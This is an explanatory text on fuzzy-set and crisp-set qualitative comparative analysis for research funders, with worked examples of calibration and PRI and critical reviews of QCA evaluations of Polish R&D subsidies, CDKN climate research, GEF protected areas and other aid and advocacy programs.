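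### Placing a grant in the truth table

A truth table has no rows for partial membership, so each fuzzy case has to go into one of the ordinary rows. A case's membership in a row is its lowest score across the row's conditions, after subtracting its score from 1 for each condition the row marks as absent.

Suppose a grant scores 0.8 for an experienced lead, 0.3 for regular feedback and 0.6 for a long period of funding. Its score for lacking regular feedback is 1 minus 0.3, or 0.7, so its membership in `E*m*F` is 0.6, the lowest of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Its membership is 0.4 in `E*m*f`, 0.3 in each of the two rows that combine an experienced lead with feedback, and 0.2 in each of the four rows with a newcomer. The grant is assigned to `E*m*F` because that is the only row where its membership is above 0.5.

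Each grant belongs to exactly one row, the one in which its membership is above 0.5, unless it scores exactly 0.5 on a condition. For any other score, either the condition or its absence is above 0.5, but never both. A score of 0.5 limits the grant's membership to 0.5 or less in every row, so the grant belongs to none of them. Rutten compares this to throwing away data.

A grant also affects truth table rows in which its membership is below 0.5. Analysts calculate each row's consistency from the partial memberships of all the cases, so the score of a row with only one grant in it can reflect the whole portfolio. They should therefore read the consistency alongside the number of cases with membership above 0.5 in that row. A row with no such case is still a logical remainder, even if many grants have a membership of 0.2 or 0.3 in it, so fuzzy scores do not solve the problem of limited diversity.

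Once the analyst has coded the rows, minimization works as it did with crisp sets. Grants with memberships of 0.55 and 0.95 fall in the same row, and the difference between them matters only through the consistency score. For this reason Rutten considers QCA a threshold method even in its fuzzy form, and he is more accepting of crisp sets than Rubinson and Ragin are. The crossover is therefore the most important of the three anchors.

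### Skewed scores and the PRI measure

When most cases have low scores in a configuration, the configuration can look sufficient for both success and failure. The six grants below are scored for a configuration that few of them fit, such as a newcomer with a very large budget.

| Grant | Configuration (x) | Success (y) | Failure (1 − y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
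| R | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| S | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| T | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| U | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The configuration's consistency is 1.7/2.0 = 0.85 for success and 2.0/2.0 = 1.00 for failure. Both pass a threshold of 0.8, although the same combination cannot reliably lead to opposite results. This contradiction arises because grants Q to U have such low membership scores in the configuration that none exceeds the same grant's score for success or for failure, so all five support both claims. Only grant P is more in the configuration than out of it, and P was mostly a failure.

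Crisp sets do not have this problem, because a case outside a configuration scores 0 and adds nothing to either sum. With fuzzy sets, analysts use a second measure, proportional reduction in inconsistency (PRI). It removes the part of each score that fits success and failure equally well:

`PRI = [sum of min(x, y) − sum of min(x, y, 1 − y)] / [sum of x − sum of min(x, y, 1 − y)]`

For the six grants, the sum of the three-way minimums is 1.7. The PRI for success is (1.7 − 1.7)/(2.0 − 1.7) = 0, and for failure it is (2.0 − 1.7)/(2.0 − 1.7) = 1. So the data don't support the claim about success. They do support the claim about failure, but only because of grant P. A large gap between the PRI and the ordinary consistency is a warning sign. In the earlier example with grants A to D, the gap is small, with a PRI of 0.88 and an ordinary consistency of 0.92.

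Ragin's country data show that a set with low scores can easily pass the consistency test. Most of the 136 countries are fully out of the set of developed countries, and the claim that developed countries are democratic has a consistency of 0.99. The claim that at least moderately developed countries are democratic has a lower consistency, 0.95, but Ragin considers it the more demanding test because higher scores in a condition are less likely to stay below the scores in the outcome. Its coverage of the democracies is also higher, at 0.52 compared with 0.35.

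Rutten does not think PRI solves the underlying problem. A grant like Q, which succeeded with little of the configuration, took some other route, yet it still raises the consistency of a route it did not follow. Buche (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)*, proposes changing the formulas for consistency and coverage to exclude cases irrelevant to the relation being tested. He also reviewed 139 published articles on or using the method and found that the applications largely fell short of the standards he set out. A funder reading a fuzzy-set evaluation should therefore look for the PRI scores and not assume that somebody checked them.

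### Rubrics for judging research

Many features of research cannot be measured with a simple count. Evaluators can score them with a rubric that lists levels and describes the evidence each level requires. A rubric for "research that others rely on" might have four levels.

| Score | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | Another team built on the result and found that it held up |
| 0.7 | Another team used the result but did not check it |
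| 0.3 | Other researchers discussed the result but nobody used it |
| 0 | Nobody outside the project took it up |

The crossover lies between discussion and use, so no grant can score 0.5. For each level, Rutten asks what it means for a case to be there and how an evaluator would recognize such a case. The number of levels should depend on how many distinctions the concept supports. If the officers cannot describe the difference between 0.7 and 0.8, they should not use both.

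Judging cases one at a time also lets evaluators consider context. In Rutten's example, a household with £1,700 a month may be unable to make ends meet in London, while one with £1,400 manages in Blackpool. Similarly, three uses of a result might be a lot in a specialty with ten researchers but very few in one with thousands. Rutten considers case-by-case calibration the most accurate kind, though also the most laborious.

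*Calibration*, another chapter of the online book on the R package QCA, advises against letting experts assign scores directly. It lists five problems that Jay Verkuilen identified in 2005: the scores are hard to interpret, unreliable for abstract concepts, biased by the expert's views, lacking any measure of uncertainty, and difficult to combine across judges. A written rubric helps most with interpretation. It also lets two officers score the same grants separately and see where they disagree, but it cannot stop both from favoring a researcher they like.

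The numbers in a rubric are also partly arbitrary. Rutten gives two equally plausible scales, one with 0.70 for "mostly" and the other with 0.75. The order of the levels and the side of the crossover each one falls on are meaningful, but the exact distances between them are not. The consistency formula adds up the scores as if those distances were meaningful too, so a row that scores 0.81 instead of 0.79 may be above the threshold because of the numbers someone chose for the verbal levels.

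In Ragin's indirect method, the researcher uses judgment to sort cases into groups, for example six groups scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and then uses a regression to predict each case's score from a numerical measure. When Ragin applied this method to national income, with roughly the same criteria as before, Turkey's score rose from 0.08 to about 0.40. He recommends it for researchers who lack the outside standards that the direct method requires.

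Rutten warns that combining a crisp outcome with fuzzy conditions inflates consistency almost by default. If the foundation scores success as yes or no but scores the conditions by degrees, every successful grant has an outcome score of 1, which no configuration score can exceed.

### Why the portfolio's average is a poor anchor

If a funder has no outside standard and uses the average of its own grants as the crossover, one extreme result can change how the other grants are scored. Suppose ten grants had 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 40 independent uses. The average is 5, so only one grant counts as more successful than not. Without that grant the average is about 1.1, and the grants with two and three uses become successes. The median is no better as a standard, because it puts about half of any portfolio with varied results on each side of the crossover, whether the research was excellent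 or useless.

Rutten rejects averages and percentiles as thresholds because cases just above and just below them are usually alike. He makes an exception when the concept itself is relative, as in "above-average crime area". Otherwise he prefers thresholds from outside the data. For poor households, the minimum wage could serve as the threshold, since a government sets it with some idea of what people need to live on. If no outside threshold is available, analysts can look for gaps in the data and examine the cases on either side, though in a small portfolio a gap may only mean that the funder happened to make no grants in between.

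Even a threshold based on knowledge of the cases needs scrutiny. *Calibration* describes how Benoît Rihoux and Gisèle De Meur studied which European democracies survived between the world wars. They first counted a country as developed if its national product per person was above $600, then lowered the line to $550. They justified the change by pointing to a natural gap in the data and to the difference between Finland, at $590, and Estonia, at $468. A clustering program would have put the line at $626, with both countries below it.

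The new line also took Finland out of a contradictory row. In the study's first truth table, which TASO reproduces, Finland shared that row with Estonia, although Finland's democracy survived and Estonia's did not. The two countries may well have differed in development, as the analysts believed, but the change also made the outcome easier to explain, and a reader who sees only the final threshold cannot tell how much that mattered.

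## Evaluations of research and innovation funding

The closest documented parallel to an analysis of a research funder's grants comes from Poland, where the National Centre for Research and Development, a government agency, pays companies to do research and development. Krupnik, Szczucka and colleagues (2023), in *The potential of consecutive qualitative comparative analysis as a systematic strategy*, describe three QCA models from two evaluations of these subsidies. The evaluators used what they learned from each model to design the next, a procedure the paper calls consecutive QCA. According to Krupnik and colleagues, most evaluations that use QCA stop after one round.

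### Two subsidy schemes and three models

The first evaluation covered Measure 1.1.1 of the Smart Growth program, which had a budget of €2.7 billion for 2015–2021. The second covered an older scheme, Measure 1.4 of the Innovative Economy program, which had €447 million for 2007–2014. Companies and consortia applied with a specific project, and the agency wanted them to bring breakthrough innovations to the Polish market. The evaluators therefore defined success as income from the subsidized innovation.

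Earlier research had found that R&D subsidies raise sales of innovative products on average, though not in every company that receives one. One explanation is the Matthew effect, which the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1968. Applied to subsidies, it means that already strong companies win the money, use it well and end up further ahead.

| | Model 1 | Model 2a | Model 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
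| Scheme | newer | older | older |
| Data | agency records | agency records | agency records and interviews |
| Conditions | 5 | 7 | 6, merged from 13 |
| Companies, according to the text | 36 | 89 | 34 |
| Companies, according to the figure | 36 | 82 | 35 |
| Consistency | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Coverage | 0.83 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Paths to success | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Krupnik and colleagues do not explain in the article why the numbers of companies differ. Missing data could explain a drop from 89 companies to 82, but not an increase from 34 to 35. The differences are small, but in a model with few companies on each path, a single company can affect the result.

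### The first round measured success too early

In Model 1, companies succeeded if they were larger than a microenterprise (in the European Union, a firm with fewer than ten employees) and had experience bringing new products to market. This result agreed with the Matthew effect, but its consistency of 0.75 is low.

The evaluators then interviewed companies and found two problems. The first was that the analysis had counted many companies as failures because they had no income yet, though they were likely to have some soon. It included companies that started their projects three years before the study, so a company with a two-year project would have had only one year to sell anything. This alone could have produced the main finding. If large, experienced companies get products to market sooner, they will look more successful in an early evaluation even if the small ones catch up later.

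The second evaluation chose projects that had ended three years earlier, which may still be too short a gap for some kinds of research. ERC's *Follow-the-Grant* (2025), a British study that did not use QCA, followed 16 collaborative R&D grants for three to eight years after they ended, and its researchers often had to track down participants who had changed jobs.

The second problem was that the model lacked important conditions. The interviews suggested that success also depended on the project's importance to the company's strategy, how well the company knew its market and whether the market had been disrupted. The model also could not explain why some inexperienced microenterprises had succeeded.

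### The second round had more conditions but no clear story

Before the second evaluation, the team reviewed 69 papers on R&D subsidies and drew up a long list of possible conditions. For Model 2a they chose seven that they could score from agency records:

- The company was large.
- It had been on the market for at least five years.
- It had experience of implementing innovations.
- It used a subcontractor in the project.
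- Its technology was past an early stage of readiness.
- It already had similar products.
- The solution already existed on the market.

Seven conditions give 128 possible configurations, more than there were companies. The evaluators kept only configurations with at least two companies, so the model covers about half of the successes. Some of the model's seven paths describe large, old or experienced companies, but others describe companies without these advantages.

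The team could not interpret the paths because they did not know the companies well enough. For example, having a subcontractor seemed to matter, but the records did not show what the subcontractors did, and the condition might have been a proxy for something nobody had measured. Krupnik and colleagues admit that it is hard to argue that Model 2a was clearly better than Model 1. A consistency of 0.90 did not help the agency understand which companies to support or why.

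The evaluators asked every company in Model 2a for an interview, and 34 agreed. The interviews clarified the role of subcontractors. The important factor was formal cooperation with a partner that had the resources or skills the company lacked, either a public research unit during the R&D or another company during commercialization.

### Merging thirteen conditions into six

The interviews also gave the team 13 conditions for 34 companies. Thirteen conditions produce 8,192 possible configurations, and many different models fitted the data well. To reduce the number of conditions, the evaluators merged related ones into "macroconditions".

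| Merged condition | A company has it if |
|---|---|
| Access to resources and knowledge | it is large or linked to another enterprise, and it cooperated informally with an R&D unit before the project |
| Strategic orientation | the project is strategically important to it, and so is the revenue from the project |
| R&D experience | it has experience of R&D projects, of commercialization and of similar projects |
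| Formal cooperation | it has a public R&D unit as a subcontractor, or other companies take part in commercialization |
| Expanding existing business | it already sells similar products through the same channels |
| Stable market | there was no radical change in the market (a single condition, not merged) |

Merging conditions cuts the number of configurations from 8,192 to 64 and lets evaluators keep details that they would otherwise have to drop. But how they join the conditions affects what each merged condition means, especially when it is absent. In this model, a company has R&D experience only if it has all three kinds, so a company that had run ten R&D projects but never commercialized one would count as inexperienced.

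In the final model, companies without R&D experience succeeded if they cooperated formally with others, and the evaluators concluded that cooperation can substitute for experience. But some of these companies may have had two of the three kinds of experience and still been coded as inexperienced.

The definition of strategic orientation is also unclear. The article's formula requires both the project and its revenue to be important, while the text uses "or". A company with only one of the two would be in the set under the text's definition but not under the formula.

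Evaluators have a lot of freedom in how they combine conditions. The Polish team could have made 128 versions of its six conditions by keeping the same groups and brackets and only swapping "and" for "or" in some places. The team had reasons for its choices, and many of the other versions would make little sense. But someone who has seen which companies succeeded can easily find a good reason for the version that fits. Anyone using benchmarks for the number of cases a QCA needs would count six conditions here, although the evaluators had 13 to build from.

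### How much the final model can support

The evaluators divided the seven paths of Model 2b into two groups. "Motivated learners" were companies that made up for a lack of experience through their strategy or formal cooperation. "Pragmatic entrepreneurs" used their existing clients and their experience with comparable products. This grouping is more useful to a funder than advice to support large, experienced companies, because it suggests, for example, that the agency could help newcomers find partners.

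However, the evidence for it is thin. With 34 companies and seven paths, there are about five companies per path, although one company can be on several paths. Any companies that failed leave fewer successes to support each path. The model also accounts for every success, but some of what it explains is probably luck, because some products sell for reasons unrelated to the six conditions, such as a competitor going out of business.

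The choice of companies may also have improved the model's results. Only 34 of the 89 agreed to an interview, and companies whose products sold may have been more willing to talk. The managers interviewed already knew how their projects had turned out, so they may have remembered successful products as strategically important from the beginning and failed ones as side projects. The importance of the revenue is an even more doubtful condition because it is so close to the outcome, income from the project.

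Many rival models fitted the data, so the consistency of 0.96 cannot show that this one is right. The evaluators chose it using their knowledge of the companies, as QCA guides recommend, but they built and assessed it on the same companies. Krupnik and colleagues hope others will test it on other R&D subsidies. The 36 companies from the first evaluation would also be a useful test now that their products have had more time to sell, provided the evaluators fixed the six definitions before looking at the companies' income.

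It is difficult to say why results change from one round to the next. Between Model 1 and Model 2a, the evaluators changed the scheme, the sample, the timing of the outcome and the conditions. Any of these changes may have made the Matthew effect less clear. Krupnik and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between flexibility and coherence. Evaluators can improve a model by changing the definitions as they learn, but they need to keep the definitions the same to check whether a finding holds.

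### Which climate research reached policymakers

In an earlier study, the Climate and Development Knowledge Network (CDKN) analyzed its own research projects. CDKN uses money from the British and Dutch governments to commission research that it hopes will influence climate policy in developing countries. *Shedding light on causal recipes for development research uptake* (Scholz, Kirbyshire and Simister, 2016) describes how CDKN's evaluation staff, who had no training in QCA, looked for the combinations of conditions that led policymakers and practitioners to take up the research within two years.

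Only 20 of CDKN's roughly 50 completed projects had full information on the outcome and all the conditions. The staff shortlisted 13 conditions, including demand from policymakers, an earlier relationship between researchers and their audience, clear communication and the quality of the research. One researcher scored the projects on a four-point scale and recorded the reasons in a file for each one, and a second researcher checked the scores. The staff then converted the scores to yes or no and ran a crisp-set analysis, which found three paths to uptake. Research quality was present in every project with uptake, so the staff call it a "gatekeeper" condition.

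They measured quality mainly by submission to and acceptance by peer-reviewed journals, but also counted publication in respected policy outlets. If nearly all 20 projects met that standard, quality would be necessary only in a trivial sense.

Two other conditions have a more serious problem because they may be results of uptake. One is influence on discourse, which Scholz and colleagues define partly as uptake of the research outside policy circles. The other is alignment with CDKN's other work during the project, such as writing for its website or speaking at its events. Scholz and colleagues acknowledge that a project's success in influencing policy often shapes this alignment. A path that includes either condition may show only that influential research attracts attention, which a funder cannot use to select proposals.

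Scholz and colleagues also warn of selection bias, because most of the 20 projects dated from 2010 to 2012 and CDKN later changed how it commissioned research. The threshold for success was also low: research counted as taken up if policymakers were still discussing it and intended to use it. CDKN planned to add 15 to 20 projects a year, which would have provided cases from the newer commissioning process and made this another QCA done in successive rounds.

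They found that QCA did not give CDKN clear answers but did indicate which of CDKN's assumptions needed closer examination. They recommend it as part of ongoing evaluation only for organizations that already collect suitable data and have a theory of how their work leads to change.

### What made articles highly cited

A much larger dataset does not solve the problem of conditions that overlap with the outcome. *A Fuzzy-Set Qualitative Comparative Analysis of Publications on the Fuzzy Sets Theory* (Castelló-Sirvent, 2022) analysed 1,956 journal articles published between 1977 and 2021. The outcome was an article's total citations. The six conditions were its age, its citations per year, how much readers of a research database had used it since 2013, its number of references, whether it had a single author and whether it dealt with sustainability.

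The analysis produced five paths to high impact, with consistencies from 0.89 to 0.997. The most consistent path covers older articles with many citations per year that are not about sustainability. But total citations equal age multiplied by citations per year, so this path is close to true by arithmetic. Castelló-Sirvent set the crossover points at 11 years and about 0.95 citations per year. An article above both must have more than ten citations, which exceeds the crossover of eight for high impact.

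Each of the five paths includes either citations per year or use by readers, which nobody knows when an article comes out. Castelló-Sirvent presents the paths as strategies that academics can follow, but an author controls only the topic, the number of authors and the number of references. A funder must likewise distinguish what it knows when it awards a grant from what it learns afterward.

The study also reports that not being about sustainability is a necessary condition for an article to achieve great impact, with a necessity score of 0.99. This condition is trivial, because only about one article in a hundred was about sustainability. Castelló-Sirvent notes that research on sustainability with these methods is recent, so articles on it have had less time to collect citations.

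### Funded projects without an unfunded comparison

UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, commissioned Frontier Economics' *Rapid Evidence Review of Counterfactual Methodologies to Evaluate Research & Innovation Programmes* (2024) to learn which methods could show what its programs achieve. The review included 16 evaluations of research and innovation programs. Their most common method was difference-in-differences, which compares how funded and unfunded groups change over time, but QCA was also commonly used. The review found more studies of innovation than of research.

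Frontier Economics recommends fuzzy-set QCA when the funded and comparison groups are small and the conditions for success vary by degree. It warns that the findings may not apply elsewhere and that the views of researchers and participants can bias them. It also says that average results can mislead research funders because many projects fail while a few succeed on a large scale, which is an argument for looking at combinations of conditions.

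The recommendation assumes a comparison group. The Polish evaluators and CDKN analyzed only projects that had received money, so their results cannot show whether the money mattered. A large, experienced company might have developed and sold the same product without a subsidy. If so, an agency that followed Model 1 would fund the companies that needed the money least.

A funder could reduce this problem by including rejected applicants and treating funding as one of the conditions. If experienced teams succeeded with or without a grant, while newcomers succeeded only with one, the funder would have a reason to support more newcomers. The comparison would still be imperfect, because funders try to reject weaker proposals. It would also take more work, since the funder may need permission to collect data from people it turned down.

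## Evaluations of aid and advocacy portfolios

Some aid evaluators have had an unfunded comparison group, which the Polish team and CDKN lacked. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects, evaluated its own and the United Nations Development Programme's support for protected areas such as national parks. The evaluators compared 30 areas, 12 with GEF support and 18 without. They counted an area as a success if illegal activity there was declining.

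Befani worked on the analysis, and her guide reproduces the data. The evaluators scored each area on 28 yes-or-no conditions covering management, relations with nearby communities and surroundings, which allow more than 268 million configurations. A model with ten conditions produced twelve combinations, seven of which described one area each. Befani kept the conditions that the most common combinations shared, ran the analysis again and repeated this until four were left: trained staff, information for local communities, consultation of those communities, and the presence of threatened species or valuable resources. All 23 areas with these four conditions succeeded.

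This is less impressive than it sounds. Because 27 of the 30 areas succeeded, predicting success everywhere would have been wrong only three times. Three of the four conditions were present in 28 areas, so consultation was the only one that varied much. Befani also narrowed the list after seeing which combinations went with success.

The evaluators then added GEF support as a condition. The table leaves out threatened species and valuable resources.

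| Trained staff | Information | Consultation | GEF support | Areas | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 9 | 9 |
| yes | yes | yes | no | 14 | 14 |
| yes | yes | no | yes | 2 | 2 |
| yes | yes | no | no | 1 | 0 |
| yes | no | yes | yes | 1 | 0 |
| yes | no | no | no | 1 | 0 |
| no | yes | no | no | 2 | 2 |

Overall, 11 of the 12 supported areas succeeded, and so did 16 of the 18 others. From the average success rates, the support would appear to have made almost no difference.

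### Comparing cases that differ in one condition

Befani looks for groups of cases that match on every condition in the model except one. If their outcomes are the same, that condition made no difference in those circumstances. If their outcomes differ, she treats the condition as an INUS condition in those circumstances. This reasoning follows John Stuart Mill's method of difference.

The first two rows of the table differ only in support, and every area in them succeeded. GEF support therefore made no visible difference where an area had staff, information and consultation. The next two rows also differ only in support, but here the two supported areas succeeded and the unsupported one failed. Befani suggests that the support may be more effective where communities have fewer opportunities for consultation. A fund could use this finding to decide where to spend limited money.

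The evidence for it is one failed area, which matches the two successful areas if only the conditions in the model are compared. In the full data, both successful areas differ from the failed one on 13 of the 28 conditions. They had good leadership, clear boundaries and help from other donors, their communities took an active part in decisions, and they were easier to reach. GEF support may have caused some of these differences, but it probably does not explain the easier access.

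Befani reports a second comparison, among areas that were valuable, hard to reach and free of pressure from development. Two such areas had GEF support and succeeded, and one had no support and failed. But the failed area is the same one as in the first comparison. The two successful areas also had staff, information and consultation, and all 14 unsupported areas with that combination succeeded. The first comparison therefore implies that these two areas did not need the support, while the second suggests that the support made the difference.

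The team tried these comparisons only toward the end of the evaluation and had no time for the case studies that might have explained the results. Befani presents the results as hypotheses that nobody followed up, and notes that the final evaluation also drew on other methods.

Her guide contains a more closely matched comparison, from the study of mobile phone reports about broken water points. This part of the study asked whether local governments or service providers in eight initiatives processed the reports they received. Five initiatives had the same scores on six of the seven conditions considered for this outcome, including phone reception, technical support and skilled staff. The seventh was whether the government or service provider met most of the running costs. It met them and processed the reports in three of the five initiatives, while in the other two it did not meet them and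 nobody processed the reports. The close match makes these cases better evidence than the protected areas, but they still differ on conditions recorded for other parts of the study, such as whether there was enough money for repairs. An authority that takes the reports seriously may also be more willing to pay for the system, so the payment may be a sign of commitment and not the cause of success.

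### Two ways to help girls into school

Befani takes the evaluation of budget support to fourteen African governments from a 2013 study by Holvoet and Inberg. Girls' enrollment in primary school rose in nine of the countries. The evaluators wanted to know which of two policy instruments worked better: a working group on gender, or targets and indicators for girls in the document donors use to assess a government's performance. They also recorded whether primary education was free and whether the country received a lot of aid for it.

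Befani compares the six countries that had both free schooling and high aid. Enrollment rose in all four that had a working group (Ethiopia, Malawi, Mozambique and Tanzania) and in neither of the two without one (Gambia and Zambia). It rose in three of the four countries with gender indicators and in one of the two without them. She concludes that, in these favorable conditions, setting up a working group makes a bigger difference than adding gender indicators.

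The conclusion depends on two countries. Zambia had indicators but no working group, and Malawi had a working group but no indicators. Without them, the two instruments would explain the other four countries equally well. Niger succeeded without a working group, but it is not in the comparison because its schooling was not free. Across all fourteen countries, the presence or absence of a working group matches the outcome in thirteen, and the presence or absence of indicators matches it in twelve.

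A government that sets up a working group may already care more about girls' schooling than its neighbors do, so a donor that insists on working groups may not get the same results. A matched comparison can account for this difference only if the evaluators recorded it as a condition. Donors could learn more by finding out what the working groups in the eight countries did.

### Seven countries and only one failure

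Florian Schatz and Katharina Welle of the consultancy Itad published a paper in 2016 on lessons from three uses of QCA, including the water study and an evaluation of the Medicines Transparency Alliance. The alliance brought together governments, companies and civil society groups in seven countries to improve access to essential medicines. In *Medicines Transparency Alliance (MeTA) Evaluation*, Stedman-Bryce, Schatz and colleagues (2015) tested the alliance's premise that transparency and accountability lead to better policies on medicines.

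The evaluators based their model on the political scientist John Kingdon's theory of how issues get onto the political agenda. The model has three intermediate outcomes: policymakers recognize a problem, the interested parties discuss solutions, and the issue gains political support. The evaluators listed 13 conditions that might contribute to these, such as media reporting and the ability of civil society groups to take part. The final outcome was better use of evidence in policies on access to medicines, which six of the seven countries achieved.

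The evaluators concluded that recognition of the problem and active discussion mattered most, and that countries could succeed without political support. Clear communication with policymakers was the essential condition for recognizing the problem, though Jordan managed without it. Consistent engagement and capable civil society groups were important for active discussion. Transparency had a limited role, since collecting and publishing data helped mainly when people used the data in discussions. The evaluators advised against spending on political support and said that public education campaigns in Uganda and Zambia had not improved the chances of success.

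This advice goes further than the data allow. With only one failure, any condition that only the unsuccessful country lacked would explain all seven results, and with thirteen conditions there are many chances for that to happen. Stedman-Bryce and colleagues recognized they had few cases for so many conditions and ran a second analysis without Kingdon's theory. Three of the four conditions it identified matched the first analysis. But both analyses used the same seven countries, so any peculiarity of those countries would affect both.

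The GEF evaluators had a similar problem when they compared eight national systems of protected areas on twelve conditions. Five of the systems functioned well. A clear division of responsibility between institutions separates these five from the other three when it is combined with any one of an adequate legal framework, transparent finances or transparent decision-making. A government therefore could not use these data to decide whether to reform its laws or its accounts.

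### What drew a response to investigative journalism

The Hivos evaluation had many more cases. The evaluators, from the University of Leuven in Belgium, analyzed 43 of the 87 finished articles and broadcasts from the Kenyan fund and 217 of the 527 from the Tanzanian one. They used ten conditions, two describing the journalist and eight describing the work, and analyzed four outcomes in each country. According to Pattyn and colleagues, these eight analyses produced the following numbers of paths.

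| Outcome | Kenya | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful actors responded | 3 | 8 |
| Powerful actors did not respond | 5 | 11 |
| Citizens responded | 5 | 3 |
| Citizens did not respond | 6 | 2 |

The two funds have 43 paths between them, which the evaluators had to translate into simpler terms or recommendations. One Kenyan path covers work by a highly educated journalist, published in a national outlet, with strong coverage of both wrongdoing and the background of the problem. To explain it, the evaluators interviewed a journalist whose television documentary about an election audit had led to a press conference and a national debate.

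High education is part of this path because of how the evaluators calibrated it. They first planned to count a diploma as high education, but nearly all the Kenyan journalists had at least that. Because a condition needs to vary, they raised the crossover so that only those with a university degree were more in the set than out. The need for variation is a weaker reason than evidence that a degree changes how journalists work.

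In Tanzania, experienced journalists were associated with a lack of response from powerful actors. Local staff said this confirmed their intuition that experience is not the same as talent. Older journalists had trained under a repressive political system, and some felt too senior to take advice from the fund's mentors. This finding is useful to a fund that considers experience when it chooses applicants, but the staff could probably have explained the opposite result just as well, for example by pointing to experienced journalists' contacts.

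The evaluators had too little information on outcomes in either country, so they sent a survey to all the journalists and interviewed some of them. The journalists rated how far their own work focused on wrongdoing. Pattyn and colleagues admit that ratings by the evaluators would have been more objective, but the evaluators lacked the time and money. The evaluators first chose conditions to explain the response of powerful actors, then added the response of citizens as an outcome and kept the same conditions. The resulting paths explained very few of the cases in which citizens responded or failed to respond.

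### Missing data, changing scores and cost

QCA cannot use a case with a missing score, so evaluators must find the information, estimate it, or drop either the case or the condition. Befani suggests deciding which to drop by counting the known scores that would be lost either way. Suppose a foundation is comparing 30 grants on eight conditions, and six grants have no score for one condition. Dropping the condition loses 24 known scores, while dropping the six grants loses 42, so the foundation should drop the condition. If only two grants lack the score, dropping them loses 14 known scores and dropping the condition loses 28. But this count gives every score equal weight. If the two grants are the portfolio's only failures, the foundation should keep them so that it can compare successes with failures.

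Failures are often the hardest cases to learn about. Pattyn and colleagues report that grant recipients may be unwilling to share information about them and that donors often want to hear mostly about successes. The Hivos evaluators used an introductory workshop to explain why they needed the unsuccessful articles and broadcasts. Some local staff had been skeptical because they were used to evaluations that hold a program to account.

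Some outcomes take too long to appear for an evaluation to capture them. Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) commissioned Itad to study its projects on citizen empowerment and accountability. Befani reports that in a pilot round, the evaluators saw improvements in local services but not in national ones. They also saw governments respond better to violence against women, but no change in reports of violence or in social norms. They tried to analyze national services and reports of violence anyway, but judged the results unreliable.

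The next round, the third example in Schatz and Welle's paper, covered 50 projects that helped citizens hold public services to account. DFID's *Evaluation of Empowerment and Accountability & Design Stage of Gender Work Evaluation* dates the analysis to between July 2015 and February 2016. Itad's *What works for social accountability* announced the findings only in July 2017 and described the process as "a long and arduous road".

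Evaluators may also change the scores as they learn. In an evaluation of zones meant to be free of child labor, the team first counted a zone as a success if it met at least four of seven criteria, and 24 zones passed. The team was not sure that the zones with exactly four had met them for the right reasons, so it raised the requirement to five, and 15 passed. Then it dropped one criterion and required four of the remaining six, and 22 passed. Befani considers the first change sensible because it made the team more confident that the successes were real. But that change reclassified nine zones as failures, though nothing in the zones had changed. Readers need to know whether the explanation of success was the same under all three definitions.

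Correcting one score can also improve the findings. In the water study, the evaluators first counted a Ugandan initiative as having processed its reports, although the authority had not met the running costs. A later case study found that the system had not worked as well as reported. If the initiative counts as a failure, all four initiatives whose running costs were met succeeded, and all four whose costs were not met failed. Meeting those costs would then be necessary for success in every case studied, not only in favorable circumstances.

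Befani warns that evaluators cannot predict the cost of a QCA precisely, because the first results rarely confirm their original theory. Usually they add conditions, look for new data, or remove conditions because the results are too complicated, and then run the analysis again. The Hivos evaluation took more than a year. Pattyn and colleagues advise collecting data on many possible conditions from the start, since there may be no budget for a second survey. The extra conditions help evaluators explain contradictory cases, but also make it more likely that they will find a model that fits by chance.

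### Results that funders can use

According to Schatz, QCA alone is unlikely to meet a client's expectations, because it does not measure a program's net effect or explain in detail how the program worked. A client may want both from an impact evaluation. Itad's evaluators combined QCA with other methods. In the evaluation of the medicines alliance, they visited Kyrgyzstan, Uganda and Zambia to find out whether the alliance had contributed to the conditions that seemed important. Interviewees said there had been no open discussion between government, business and civil society before the alliance began.

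Oxfam commissioned a review of its evaluations of projects that aimed to change policy or give citizens more influence. Meuer, Ellersiek and colleagues used fuzzy-set QCA to find combinations of strategies that had changed policy or widened political space. Their post on Oxfam's blog describes the difficulties but does not give the number of projects or the combinations they found. They write that QCA experts often lack experience of evaluating advocacy and that evaluators usually know less about the cases than the people who ran the projects. They therefore recommend regular meetings to discuss calibration and preliminary results, although these take time and money. To explain results to people without technical training, they suggest describing typical or difficult cases. In earlier evaluations they had invented characters to represent different kinds of advocacy campaign.

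A vivid character makes a path easier to understand but also more convincing, and readers may remember the successful campaigner and forget that the path contains only two projects. Evaluators who use characters or example cases should also report how many successes and failures each path includes.

Meuer and colleagues also write that QCA can provide robust results without a large dataset. The evaluations of protected areas and medicines policy give reason to doubt this, at least when almost every case succeeded. An analysis of few cases is easier to defend if the evaluators make some choices early. Dershem, Komakhidze and Berianidze (2023), in *Simple but not simplistic*, first wrote a rubric to identify which projects in a program of small projects had achieved their intended outcomes. They then used QCA to look for the conditions behind success and failure, and process tracing to study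 how those conditions contributed.

Dershem and colleagues conclude that success depended on a complex combination of conditions, and that program staff could make success more likely by focusing on these conditions when they design and run projects. This is a prediction about future projects, based on completed ones. Staff could test it by recording which new projects have the combination before anyone knows how they turn out.

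### Nobody has the right answer to check against

All these evaluators checked their results by asking local staff whether the findings made sense, running a second model on the same countries or interviewing people involved in a typical case. These checks can reveal errors, as the case study of the Ugandan initiative did. But staff can think of explanations for a false pattern, and a second model can contain the same mistake as the first. An interview about a successful documentary can show that it fits a path, but not that a similar documentary without one of the conditions would have failed.

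Befani describes evaluators repeating the analysis until they have a "good solution", one that is easy to interpret, covers most of the cases and is reliable enough to support a claim of necessity or sufficiency. These requirements are sensible for summarizing the data, but a false explanation can meet all of them, especially if the evaluators have tried many models.

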